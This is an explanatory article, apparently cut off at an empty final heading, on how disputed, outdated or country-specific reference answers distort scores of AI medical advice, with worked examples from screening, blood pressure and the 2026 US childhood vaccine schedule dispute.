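# Evaluating AI advice when the reference answers are disputed or outdated

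## What it means to score advice against a reference standard

Researchers usually evaluate an AI model's advice by asking the model questions and comparing its answers with a reference that they accept as correct, called the *reference standard*, *gold standard* or *ground truth*. In medicine, where most of this research takes place, the reference may be the option marked correct in an exam question, a clinical guideline or the opinion of a panel of physicians. The model's *measured score* is the share of its answers that match the reference. This score can differ from the model's *true accuracy*, the share of its answers that are correct, because a reference can contain mistakes, go out of date or apply only in the country that issued it.

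### One item, from the patient to the percentage

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a team mostly at Google Research built from 436 articles of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that clinicians consult while treating patients. One example concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

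A language model first turns the article's treatment section into a decision tree. In one branch, an unstable patient needs an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm. In another, a stable outpatient needs drugs to slow the heart, an anticoagulant to prevent clots, and help with risk factors. For each branch, the model then writes a description of an imaginary patient, an open question about what to do, and a list of what a good answer should contain. Automated checks remove any mention of the guideline and compare the case with the source text.

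Next, the model under test writes a management plan. Suppose the plan slows the heart and addresses the risk factors but leaves out the anticoagulant. A *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, compares the plan with the list, writes a short rationale, and assigns one of four grades: major deviation, moderate deviation, minor deviation or adherent. Only "adherent" counts as a success, and the benchmark reports the share of its 3,200 core cases that receive that grade.

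That share measures *adherence*, the agreement of advice with one named guideline, rather than correctness. On a separate set of 200 cases, nine primary care physicians scored 50.5% unaided and 70.0% with AI recommendations. Most of the gain came from fewer omissions, so part of the unaided shortfall probably reflected real lapses in care. But Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from a standard pathway, such as a second disease or the patient's wishes, so the 50.5% score does not mean that care was bad in half of the cases. They also warn that the atrial fibrillation example comes from an earlier edition of the article and may no longer be accurate.

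The judge is another source of error. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) advise choosing a judge from a different model family than the models under test, because models can strongly prefer their own family's output. In the Google benchmark, Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, although the team calibrated the judge against physicians' ratings.

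### Answer keys, physicians and guidelines

An *answer key* is a benchmark's reference standard, written down item by item. A well-known example is the key for MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. The writer of each question marks one option as correct, and a program can then score answers by counting matches. Other benchmark builders settle the correct answers with the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. The best models now score above 90% on multiple-choice examinations, so even a handful of mistakes in the key would affect a noticeable share of the answers marked wrong.

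Free-text advice can't be scored by matching it to an answer option. Researchers can instead ask physicians to rate it directly, or have physicians write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that people or a model judge then apply. McKinney and colleagues regard human review as the gold standard for such text, but note that it is hard to scale and that reviewers may disagree.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnosis requires that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of a bone marrow sample. Specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count. If a dataset's builders settle these disagreements by majority vote, each borderline cell gets a definite label, and users of the dataset cannot see that it was borderline. Gitau argues that 94% accuracy against such labels is informative but does not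 mean that the model's output matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

Clinical guidelines are the most elaborate of these references, and the way in which panels make them explains much of the trouble that follows.

### From evidence to a graded recommendation

A guideline normally begins with a systematic review of the published studies. To turn that review into advice, many panels follow GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) sets out what a panel has to judge. The panel estimates the benefits and harms of a treatment and rates its confidence in those estimates. It then considers how much patients typically care about each outcome, how certain it is of this, and how much patients differ. It may also consider cost. Finally, it makes a strong or weak recommendation for or against the treatment.

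Patients' values therefore enter every recommendation, and sometimes they do so as a number. One American panel on drugs against blood clots assumed that a typical patient would consider one stroke as bad as three serious gastrointestinal bleeds. How much can such a number matter? Andrews and colleagues give figures for beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, in patients about to have surgery on some other part of the body. Among patients with a 5% risk of a heart attack, the drugs prevent about 1.5 heart attacks per 100 patients, and they cause about 0.5 additional strokes per 100. Let *w* be the number of heart attacks that are as bad as one stroke. On these two outcomes alone, the drugs do more good than harm if

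1.5 > 0.5 × *w*, that is, if *w* < 3.

Even if two panels agree about every trial, one that sets *w* at 2 will favor beta-blockers and one that sets it at 4 will oppose them.

Costs and local resources matter because money spent on one treatment is not available for another. According to the same paper, a year's supply of an expensive drug may cost as much as one nurse's salary in the United States, four in Poland and twenty in China. In *Core GRADE 7*, a recent restatement of the approach, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) treat cost and feasibility as secondary considerations that matter most when a panel advises a whole population.

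Guideline bodies disagree on whether to consider costs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England, has its committees discuss cost effectiveness together with effectiveness. According to its manual, *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, "Evidence alone cannot determine the content of a recommendation". For new medicines, NICE now applies a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 for each additional year of life in full health, a range set by the government. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel of experts on prevention, leaves costs out of its grades. One reason it gives is to avoid the impression that it exists to limit care. Two bodies can therefore follow their own rules correctly and still publish different advice.

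The strength of a recommendation is easily lost when it is turned into a benchmark answer. NICE committees write "offer" for a strong recommendation and "consider" for a weak one. In the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* on chronic failure of transplanted lungs, "strong" means that all or almost all informed people would follow the advice. "Conditional", another word for weak, means that most would follow it but a substantial number would not. An answer key with one correct option per question leaves out that substantial number. If the key treats a "consider" recommendation as the correct answer, a model that rightly recommends a different option to one of these patients loses the point. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) argues more broadly that guidelines set generic professional standards and do not describe the best treatment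 for an individual.

### Four ways in which a reference can fail

Some reference answers are wrong from the start. The simplest case is a slip, where someone marked option B and meant C. Whole guidelines can also be wrong. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy after the menopause substantially reduced the risk of heart disease, and panels issued what physicians took to be strong recommendations for it. Randomized trials later showed that the therapy gave no such protection, at least in women well past the menopause. Andrews and colleagues point out that the evidence had supported only a weak recommendation, perhaps even one against the therapy. A benchmark built from those guidelines would have penalized a model that was cautious about recommending it.

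*The reference answer was right but is now outdated.* Suppose a 43-year-old American woman at average risk of breast cancer asks whether she needs a mammogram, and a model replies that she should have one now and every two years after that. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommended that women in their 40s decide individually with their clinician. The USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) recommends that all women have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. Breast cancer incidence among women in their 40s had risen by an average of 2.0% a year from 2015 to 2019. A grader using the 2016 recommendation would mark the model's reply wrong, even though it matches the 2024 one. Some lag is unavoidable because the task force generally takes one to two years to go from choosing a topic to issuing a final recommendation, according to the Congressional Research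 Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) distinguishes twelve kinds of revision to medical guidance, including replaced treatments, shifted thresholds, wider or narrower patient groups, and changes in strength. For that study, clinicians checked 300 model answers and called an answer clinically correct if it was consistent with the updated guidance. This check therefore still measures adherence to guidance, though to a newer edition.

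*Two authorities disagree.* In April 2026, the American College of Physicians recommended routine screening from age 50, and a discussion of risks and benefits for women in their 40s (*New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo biennial mammography*). The model's reply fails again against this reference, for the same woman in the same country. Two radiology societies immediately rejected the guidance and called it outdated (*ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*, The ASCO Post). Other American groups recommend starting at 45 (Neergaard, 2026, *When should you get a mammogram?*).

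A reference answer about breast screening may be right in only one country. According to *Breast screening supporting information*, England invites women for screening every three years from age 50 up to their 71st birthday. Breast Cancer Now's *Frequently asked questions about breast screening* attributes the long interval partly to the cost of the program. In the Canadian province of Manitoba, the starting age drops to 40 on December 31, 2026. A patient advocate interviewed in Gerrard's *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40* (2026) welcomed the change but doubted that the province had the machines and staff for it. To allow for such differences, a benchmark needs a separate answer key for each country. Bergamaschi and colleagues took a step toward this with 731 cases that include both American and international criteria.

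### Disputes about fact and disputes about values

The number of deaths prevented by screening women in their 40s is a question of fact. There is one right number, even if nobody knows it yet, and better studies can bring the estimates closer to it. How many false alarms and unnecessary treatments to accept for each prevented death is a question of values, and it may have no true answer. Two women who accept every estimate can still answer it differently, and no trial will show that one of them is mistaken.

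Real disputes often involve disagreement about both the facts and how to weigh them. The American College of Physicians and the USPSTF shared much of their evidence on breast cancer screening. According to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*, the College drew on systematic reviews that the USPSTF had also used, along with Canadian and European guidelines. The USPSTF concluded with moderate certainty that screening from age 40 has a moderate net benefit, while the College held that for women in their 40s the harms may outweigh uncertain benefits. The size of the benefit is a matter of fact, but whether the harms outweigh it depends on how much weight each is given. The College's guidance, *Screening for breast cancer in asymptomatic, average-risk adult females*, leaves that weighing to the patient. It says a woman in her 40s who prefers screening after discussing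 it should get a mammogram every two years, so for her the two bodies give the same advice.

A question that countries dispute can become factual if it is made specific enough. For example, whether a woman of 43 should have a mammogram depends partly on values, but an evaluator can check whether the English program will routinely invite her for one.

True accuracy and the *key error rate*, the share of items on which the answer key is wrong, are meaningful only when a question has a factually correct answer. When the dispute is about values, there is no hidden correct answer to estimate, but researchers can report how closely the advice follows a named body's guidance or check whether the model explained the choice fairly.

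### The model as a diagnostic test

Medical researchers ran into the problem of faulty references long before language models existed, when they evaluated tests for disease. They compare the results of the test under study, called the *index test*, with a reference standard such as a biopsy. When researchers evaluate AI advice, the model corresponds to the index test.

For yes-or-no questions, the comparison fits into a two-by-two table. In a hypothetical example, a model reads 1,000 patient messages and decides for each whether the patient needs to see a doctor the same day. A panel of physicians supplies the reference answers.

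| | Panel: yes | Panel: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: yes** | 80 true positives | 40 false positives |
| **Model: no** | 20 false negatives | 860 true negatives |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that a test labels positive, here 80 of the 100 urgent patients, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that it labels negative, here 860 of the 900 patients who can wait, or about 96%. The measured score is 940 of 1,000, or 94%, although the model missed one urgent patient in five. The score can be even more misleading when a condition is rare. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of medical notes, where a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

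These names and percentages assume that the panel is right. Suppose it overlooked a patient who did need to be seen. If the model caught her, she is among the 40 "false positives" and lowers the model's score, but if the model overlooked her too, she is among the 860 "true negatives" and raises it. When the model and the reference make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce, they have *shared errors*, which statisticians call *conditional dependence*. Shared errors are likely in medicine because, as *Position* notes, developers train many medical models on the same guidelines that later serve as references.

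One remedy is to obtain trusted labels for a smaller set of items, called a *calibration set*, and use them to measure the error rates of a judge or an answer key. Another is to re-check only the items on which the model and the reference disagree, which is called *discrepant resolution*. This saves work, but in the example it would cover only 60 messages and leave any shared errors among the other 940 uncorrected. A third is to fit a *latent class model*, a statistical model that treats the true answer as unobserved and estimates it, along with each rater's error rates, from patterns of agreement. All of these methods assume that each item has a true answer, so they can help with disputes about fact but not about values.

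## How often official guidance ages, conflicts and differs by country

Researchers have tracked guidelines over time to see when each one stops being valid. Their results give a rough idea of how many answers in an answer key are out of date by the time someone uses it.

### How long recommendations last

Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines*, examined 17 guidelines that a US government agency had sponsored in the 1990s. They asked members of the original panels whether newer evidence had made the advice outdated, and they searched the literature. Seven of the guidelines needed a major update and six a minor one. Three were still valid, and the team reached no conclusion about one. They estimated that 10% of guidelines are out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and advised reassessing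 every guideline after three years.

A long guideline may need updating because of only a few of its recommendations. Answer keys draw on recommendations one at a time, so for a benchmark it is more useful to know how quickly individual recommendations go out of date. In *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines* (2014), Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues followed 113 recommendations from four guidelines of the Spanish health system. About four years after the guideline panels' last literature search, they searched again and found that 25 of the 113, or 22%, needed updating. The estimated share still valid was 92% after one year, 86% after two, 81% after three and 78% after four. If a benchmark drew equally on recommendations of these four ages, about 16% of its answers would need updating on the day of its release.

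"Needs updating" is a loose standard, because an update may only add a new drug beside an old one that remains acceptable. *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations* (Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues, 2014) instead tracked what happened to 619 recommendations of the strongest class when 11 American heart guidelines were revised. The next edition kept 80% of them, downgraded or reversed 9%, and left out 11%. The omissions are hard to interpret, since a panel may drop advice because every doctor already follows it.

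Panels kept about 90% of recommendations that rested on several randomized trials, but only 74% of those that rested on expert opinion, case studies or customary care. An answer key built from expert opinion will therefore probably become outdated faster than one built from trials, even if both have the same date.

### Practices that trials overturn

Other advice, like the recommendations for hormone replacement therapy, was wrong all along. A *medical reversal* occurs when a better study finds that an established practice is no better than the care it replaced, or than doing less. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested a practice already in use. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 (38%) supported it and 79 (22%) were inconclusive.

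Many hospitals, for example, adopted tight control of blood sugar in intensive care after a 2001 trial in surgical patients reported that it saved lives. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators, 2009) then reported a trial of about 6,100 patients, in which 27.5% of those under tight control died within 90 days, against 24.9% of the others. A model graded against a 2008 answer key that favored tight control would have scored well for giving the more dangerous advice.

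The 40% figure can't be read as the share of medical practice that is wrong, because researchers tend to run expensive trials of established practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) later covered more than 3,000 trials. The 396 reversals are about 13% of that total, but the total includes trials of new treatments, which cannot reverse an established practice. Neither study sampled recommendations at random, so neither gives an error rate for answer keys. They do show that errors of this kind are common enough to matter and extend well beyond one specialty. Heart disease accounted for the largest share of the 396 reversals, at only 20%.

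### One body of evidence, several national answers

Up-to-date guidelines can still disagree. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, give the example of osteoporosis, a thinning of the bones that makes them break easily. Guidelines in the United States and in the German-speaking countries are both used to identify people whose fracture risk is high enough to treat, but they rely on different tools. The American guideline combines a bone density measurement with FRAX, a calculator that estimates ten-year risk from about 10 variables. The German-speaking countries use a tool whose current version estimates three-year risk from bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables.

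If a woman of 70 has fallen twice in the past year, the German tool counts her falls, but the standard version of FRAX does not. The two tools can therefore rank her differently among women her age, and a 10% risk on one is not comparable with a 10% risk on the other. Which tool predicts fractures better is a factual question, but deciding how high a risk justifies years of medication depends partly on values. Bui and colleagues call the differences "subtle but meaningful" and compare only the methods, so their example does not show how many patients would get different advice.

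The threshold for blood pressure is easier to compare. An example is a 45-year-old man at low risk of heart disease whose clinic readings are consistently 134/84.

| Guideline | Hypertension begins at | Verdict on 134/84 | Advice for this man |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, 2025 | 130/80 | Stage 1 hypertension | Change diet and habits; add a drug if the pressure is still 130/80 or higher after three to six months |
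| European Society of Cardiology, 2024 | 140/90 | "Elevated" blood pressure, short of hypertension | Change diet and habits |
| NICE, 2019 | 140/90 in the clinic, confirmed by an average of 135/85 outside it | No hypertension | Measure again within five years, or sooner because he is near the threshold |

A benchmark question that asks whether a patient has hypertension can have one answer in Chicago and another in Paris or London. No measurement of the patient's arteries could show which is correct, because panels define what counts as hypertension. Muntner, Carey and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Potential US Population Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline* that when American medical societies lowered their threshold from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017, the share of US adults with hypertension rose from 32% to 46% on the same set of readings.

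Builders of multilingual benchmarks mostly ignore such differences. Bui and colleagues found that they usually translate the questions and keep the original answers. Two benchmarks, MedExpQA and CasiMedicos, present a Spanish licensing exam in four languages and use the Spanish physicians' answers as the key in each. Their builders consulted no physicians from the other countries. Graders can also penalize advice that suits people in one country by applying another country's rubric. Bui and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a chatbot for women in India lost points because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the US.

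Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give each country its own answer. The anthropologists favored adapting answers to the culture, but medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Medical professionals in the United States leaned slightly toward adaptation, while those in Germany and Spain did not.

### Why neighbors disagree about rotavirus

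Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in small children. Before vaccination, it was about equally common in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, but only Denmark leaves the vaccine out of its national program. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) attributes this difference to the programs' goals. Denmark's program aims to prevent death and lasting harm. Rotavirus sent more than a thousand Danish children to the hospital each year but killed only about one every five years, so the health authority decided against the vaccine. The other three countries also considered the benefit of preventing hospital stays, and they recommend the vaccine for all infants.

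In 2006, the United States made the same choice as Denmark's neighbors and recommended vaccinating infants against rotavirus. The disease was then causing 55,000 to 70,000 hospitalizations and 20 to 60 deaths a year among young American children. One analysis predicted that vaccination would prevent 44,000 hospitalizations and 13 deaths by age five among the children born each year. The vaccine also causes a bowel blockage in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants. By 2017, rotavirus hospitalizations had fallen by a median of 80% across the studies in one meta-analysis.

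In 2026, disagreement of this kind broke out inside the United States, and the official American answer on rotavirus changed twice in ten weeks.

### The US childhood vaccine schedule in 2026

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published a childhood vaccine schedule every year since 1995. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), normally votes on changes, and the CDC's director decides whether to adopt them. The schedule recommends some vaccines for all children and others only for children at high risk. A third category, *shared clinical decision-making*, leaves the choice to the family and its clinician, with no default in favor of vaccination.

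In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the panel that advises the CDC on vaccines, and he later appointed others. On December 5, President Trump ordered a comparison of the American childhood vaccine schedule with those of "peer, developed countries".

On January 5, 2026, the CDC's acting director approved a new schedule that federal officials had written without the usual ACIP process. The schedule removed no vaccine altogether, but it moved rotavirus and influenza vaccines from "all children" to shared decision-making. Hepatitis A and MenACWY, a meningococcal vaccine, were recommended for high-risk children and moved to shared decision-making for the rest. The schedule also cut the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine from two or three doses to one, and adopted changes to the COVID-19 and hepatitis B recommendations that the new panel had voted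 for in 2025.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave three reasons in an accompanying assessment. First, the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than comparable countries. Second, trust in health care and vaccination rates had both fallen, and the department expected more choice to help restore confidence. Third, it considered the safety evidence too limited, and called for more placebo-controlled trials and more research on the schedule as a whole.

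The Congressional Research Service examined these reasons and found almost nothing in the assessment about the American health system, and only limited information about how much disease the vaccines prevent in the United States. The assessment also cited no study showing that weaker recommendations increase vaccination. On safety, the Service acknowledged gaps, including questions about the whole schedule that a 2013 scientific review had already raised. It objected that placebo trials are often unethical when an effective vaccine exists, and noted that all the vaccines on the schedule had gone through clinical trials.

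The number of vaccines a country recommends depends on how they are counted. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), a series critical of the government from an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, charts the schedules of 11 countries. The chart omits three vaccines that Switzerland recommends for everyone but lists on a "supplemental" schedule. Including them would bring the Swiss total to 17.

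The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, stopped endorsing the CDC's vaccine schedule and issued its own for 2026. It continued to recommend protection against 18 diseases, compared with 11 on the CDC's list for all children, according to AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule*. The academy tells parents in *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) that it bases its schedule on "ongoing review of the most recent scientific data".

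AJMC reported that 12 other national health organizations and 28 states had endorsed the academy's version. A study quoted in CIDRAP's *US states took divergent actions in absence of federal COVID vaccine guidance* also counts 28 states but makes the weaker claim that by January they no longer relied *solely* on the CDC. Anyone writing an answer key for a particular state would therefore need to look up that state's own policy.

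On March 16, in a lawsuit by the academy and other medical groups, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the January schedule. The May 2025 version came back into force. Murphy also blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving on the panel and set aside its votes. The law requires such panels to be balanced, and Murphy found that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. According to Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*, the plaintiffs argued more broadly that the agencies had skipped required procedures and acted arbitrarily. A court can accept that argument without deciding which schedule is medically better.

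The government appealed on April 29, and on June 12 it asked the court to move faster. "A single district judge has frozen the architecture of the national immunization system," it argued in the Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026). Without a working panel, it said, there would be no timely recommendations for the autumn. CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* replied that Kennedy could appoint new, qualified members at any time through the standard process. The government answered that a court might block those members too.

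In an executive order signed on May 29, between these two filings, Trump called the January assessment a "guiding resource" and told the CDC and its panel to review it and update the schedule as far as the law allowed.

On August 10, a further White House order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), recommended immunizing all children against 11 diseases: measles, mumps, rubella, diphtheria, tetanus, pertussis, polio, *Haemophilus influenzae* type B, pneumococcal disease, HPV and chickenpox. It placed rotavirus, influenza and COVID-19 under shared decision-making, and hepatitis A and B under both shared decision-making and the recommendations for high-risk groups. Its stated aims are to follow scientific evidence and the practice of peer countries, and to give parents as much choice as possible while keeping every vaccine available.

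The order tells agencies to advance these recommendations as far as the law allows and advises states to consider them when setting school requirements. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Vohnoutka (2026) reported in *Executive Order Calls For Fewer Routine Childhood Vaccines, Doctors Push Back* that it was unclear whether the order had any legal force.

The appeals court heard the case on October 6. By then the government was contesting only the block on the 13 appointees, not the suspension of the January schedule, reported Raymond (2026) in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*. A government victory would not by itself restore that schedule, but it would let Kennedy rebuild a panel that could vote for something similar. The chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy's order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified.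 A lawyer for the medical groups called the block an "important protection for America's public health". The vaccine panel had not met since March. Georgetown Law listed no decision on the appeal as of October 23. A federal judge in California had allowed a coalition of states to pursue a separate challenge to the cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

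### What a key written in each month would have marked correct

Suppose a benchmark asks, "Should every healthy infant in the United States receive the rotavirus vaccine?" and the person writing the answer key consults one authority on one date.

| Date of the key | CDC schedule in force | American Academy of Pediatrics | White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Yes | Yes | No recommendation of its own |
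| February 1 | Family and clinician decide | Yes | No recommendation of its own |
| April 1 | Yes | Yes | No recommendation of its own |
| June 1 | Yes | Yes | Endorses the January assessment as a guide |
| September 1 | Yes | Yes | Family and clinician decide |

Graded against the CDC's schedule, a model that answered "yes" all year would have been correct until January 5, wrong until March 16, and correct again after that. "Discuss it with your pediatrician" would have been the correct answer only for the ten weeks in between. If a benchmark's builders copied the federal schedule in February and never updated it, the benchmark would still mark that answer correct in the fall, more than six months after the court suspended the schedule.

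The number of HPV vaccine doses the CDC recommends also went from two or three to one and back again on the same dates. But much of the dispute here is about fact, because trials can test whether one dose protects as well as two.

An answer key can also easily lose a recommendation's conditions. Under the August order, children should receive three separate shots for measles, mumps and rubella instead of the combined vaccine "once such products are domestically available". If the key shortened this to "separate shots", a model would be marked wrong for telling a parent to use the combined vaccine now, although the order contains no instruction to wait for the separate ones.

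A change in guidance can affect many answers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) compares the 11 diseases on its list with the 18 that the CDC recommended protection against in 2024. On a test that asked, for each of the 18, whether all children should be immunized against it, a model that followed the 2024 list perfectly would score 11 out of 18, or 61%, if the answer key came from the August order.

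One of those seven lost points may come from relabeled advice. The CDC used to list the antibody against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection, under "all children", with a note that it was for young infants whose mothers had not been vaccinated. In January it moved the same advice for the same infants to the high-risk list, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the August order also puts the antibody there. If the key's author treated the two wordings as equivalent, the model's score would rise to 12 out of 18, or 67%.

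## The arithmetic of a score taken against an imperfect key

When an answer key is wrong on 10% of its items, the effect on a model's score depends on how the model answers those items. The key can lower one model's score and raise another's, rather than taking ten points off every score.

### When the model and the key err independently

Suppose every question in a benchmark has *K* options, exactly one of them correct. The model picks the correct option with probability *a*, its true accuracy, and the key's author marks it with probability *r*, so the key error rate is 1 − *r*. Assume for now that the model errs no more often on items with a faulty key than on the rest, and that wrong answers are spread evenly across the *K* − 1 wrong options.

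The model earns a point when its answer matches the key. This happens if both are right, which has probability *a* × *r*. It also happens if both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), and the two wrong answers coincide, as they do one time in *K* − 1. Adding the two cases gives

measured score = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) / (*K* − 1).

Independent errors in an answer key pull scores toward the guessing level, and the most accurate models lose the most. Suppose each question has four options and the key is right on 90% of items. A model with a true accuracy of 95% then scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 / 3, or about 85.7%, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores about 72.7%. The better model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to 13. A model that never errs scores only 90%, while one that guesses at random scores 25%, as it would with a perfect key.

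Errors in the key also change what an apparent mistake means. The 95% model loses 14.3 points, 9.5 of them on items where its answer is right and the key is wrong. About two thirds of its apparent mistakes are therefore mistakes in the key, compared with 29% for the 80% model.

The assumption that wrong answers spread evenly is false, but this has little effect on the score here. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and found that the wrong answers of two models coincide up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread would predict. Even if the 95% model picked the key's wrong option every time both were wrong, its score would rise only from 85.7% to 86.0%, because the model and the key are rarely wrong on the same item. Whether the model tends to fail on the items where the key is faulty matters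 much more.

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), which studies benchmarks written by language models, uses a simpler formula. It assumes that two models match the faulty part of the key equally often, so the true gap between them is the observed gap divided by the share of sound items. Under that assumption, the 15-point gap would shrink to 13.5 points. It shrinks by another half point because the weaker model makes more mistakes and so matches the key's mistakes more often by chance.

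The same paper concludes that unbiased noise in a key does not affect the statistical significance of a ranking. That is true of an observed gap, but noise shrinks the gap between models, and a smaller gap takes more questions to detect. By the paper's significance formula, separating a model that is 97% accurate from one that is 95% accurate by two standard errors takes about 770 questions with a perfect key and about 3,100 with a key that is right on 90% of items.

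### When they share errors

Now drop the assumption of independence. Let *e* be the key error rate. Among the items with a faulty key, let *q* be the share on which the model repeats the key's wrong answer, and *t* the share on which it gives the correct one. The sound items add the same amount to the measured score and to the true accuracy, so the two can differ only on the faulty items:

measured score − true accuracy = *e* × (*q* − *t*).

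This equation holds for any pattern of errors. A strong model whose errors are independent of the key's has a *t* near 1 and a *q* near 0, so it scores almost *e* below its true accuracy. A model that repeats the key's errors more often than it answers those items correctly scores above its true accuracy.

A benchmark built from guidelines might have 10% of its answers out of date. This rate is plausible, since about 16% of the Spanish recommendations in the earlier example would have needed some update. One model has learned the old guidance. It repeats the old answer on every outdated item and is right on 95% of the others. A second model is up to date and right on 95% of all items.

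| | Model with the old guidance | Up-to-date model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on current items | 85.5 points | 85.5 points |
| Correct answers on outdated items | 0 | 9.5 points |
| **True accuracy** | **85.5%** | **95%** |
| Points awarded on outdated items | 10 points | about 0 |
| **Measured score** | **95.5%** | **about 85.5%** |

The up-to-date model trails by ten points when it should lead by 9.5. It can't close the gap by improving, because it would score only 90% even if it answered every question correctly. A developer who retrained the first model on current guidance would see its score fall by about ten points and might well undo the change.

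A score can also be accurate by accident. If a model gave the old answer on half of the outdated items and the current answer on the other half, its measured score and its true accuracy would both be 90.5%, even though the key would have graded every outdated item wrongly. Something similar happened on an image recognition benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that on a set of re-labeled images, the score of the best of 103 models rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The new labels changed 26% of the model's original errors to correct answers, which added about nine points. They also changed 13% of its original successes to errors, which removed about eight, because the old labels had given it credit for naming things that were not in the picture.

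A score above *r* shows that a model has repeated some of the key's errors, because it can earn at most *r* from the items the key gets right. If a model scores 95.5% against a key that is 90% right, it has repeated at least 55% of the key's errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, applies this reasoning to its own labels, which it estimates to be 97.1% accurate. It warns that a score much above that "would mean agreeing with labeller error".

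### A reversal in practice

This kind of ranking reversal has happened in word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense of a word fits a sentence. In one item, an old English church stands "amid the fields". An earlier key gave the sense of "fields" as open plain, and professional lexicographers later changed it to enclosed farmland.

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, scored the same set of predictions from 11 systems on 4,861 items against the original key, a first revision and their own corrected key. On the original key, a specialized system called SANDWiCH came first with 86.6%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 85.4%. On the corrected key, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, while SANDWiCH scored 85.2% and placed sixth.

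The last round of corrections to the key turned 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. That net gain of 185 out of 4,861 items raised its score by 3.8 points. ConSeC, an older specialized system, gained 113 items and lost 79.

The specialized systems gained so little partly because of their training data. Philippov and colleagues had a frontier model relabel SemCor, the standard training collection for the task, and then retrained three older systems, including ConSeC, changing nothing else. All three improved by several points on tests that the relabeling did not change, so they had evidently learned some of their mistakes from the old labels.

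A panel of models built around GPT-5.5 selected the items for review, so the corrections might favor that model. But three lexicographers judged the items independently, and a label changed only when two of them agreed. Claude Fable 5 gained 3.3 points in the same round, though it came out after the selection and could not have influenced it.

### The yes-or-no version

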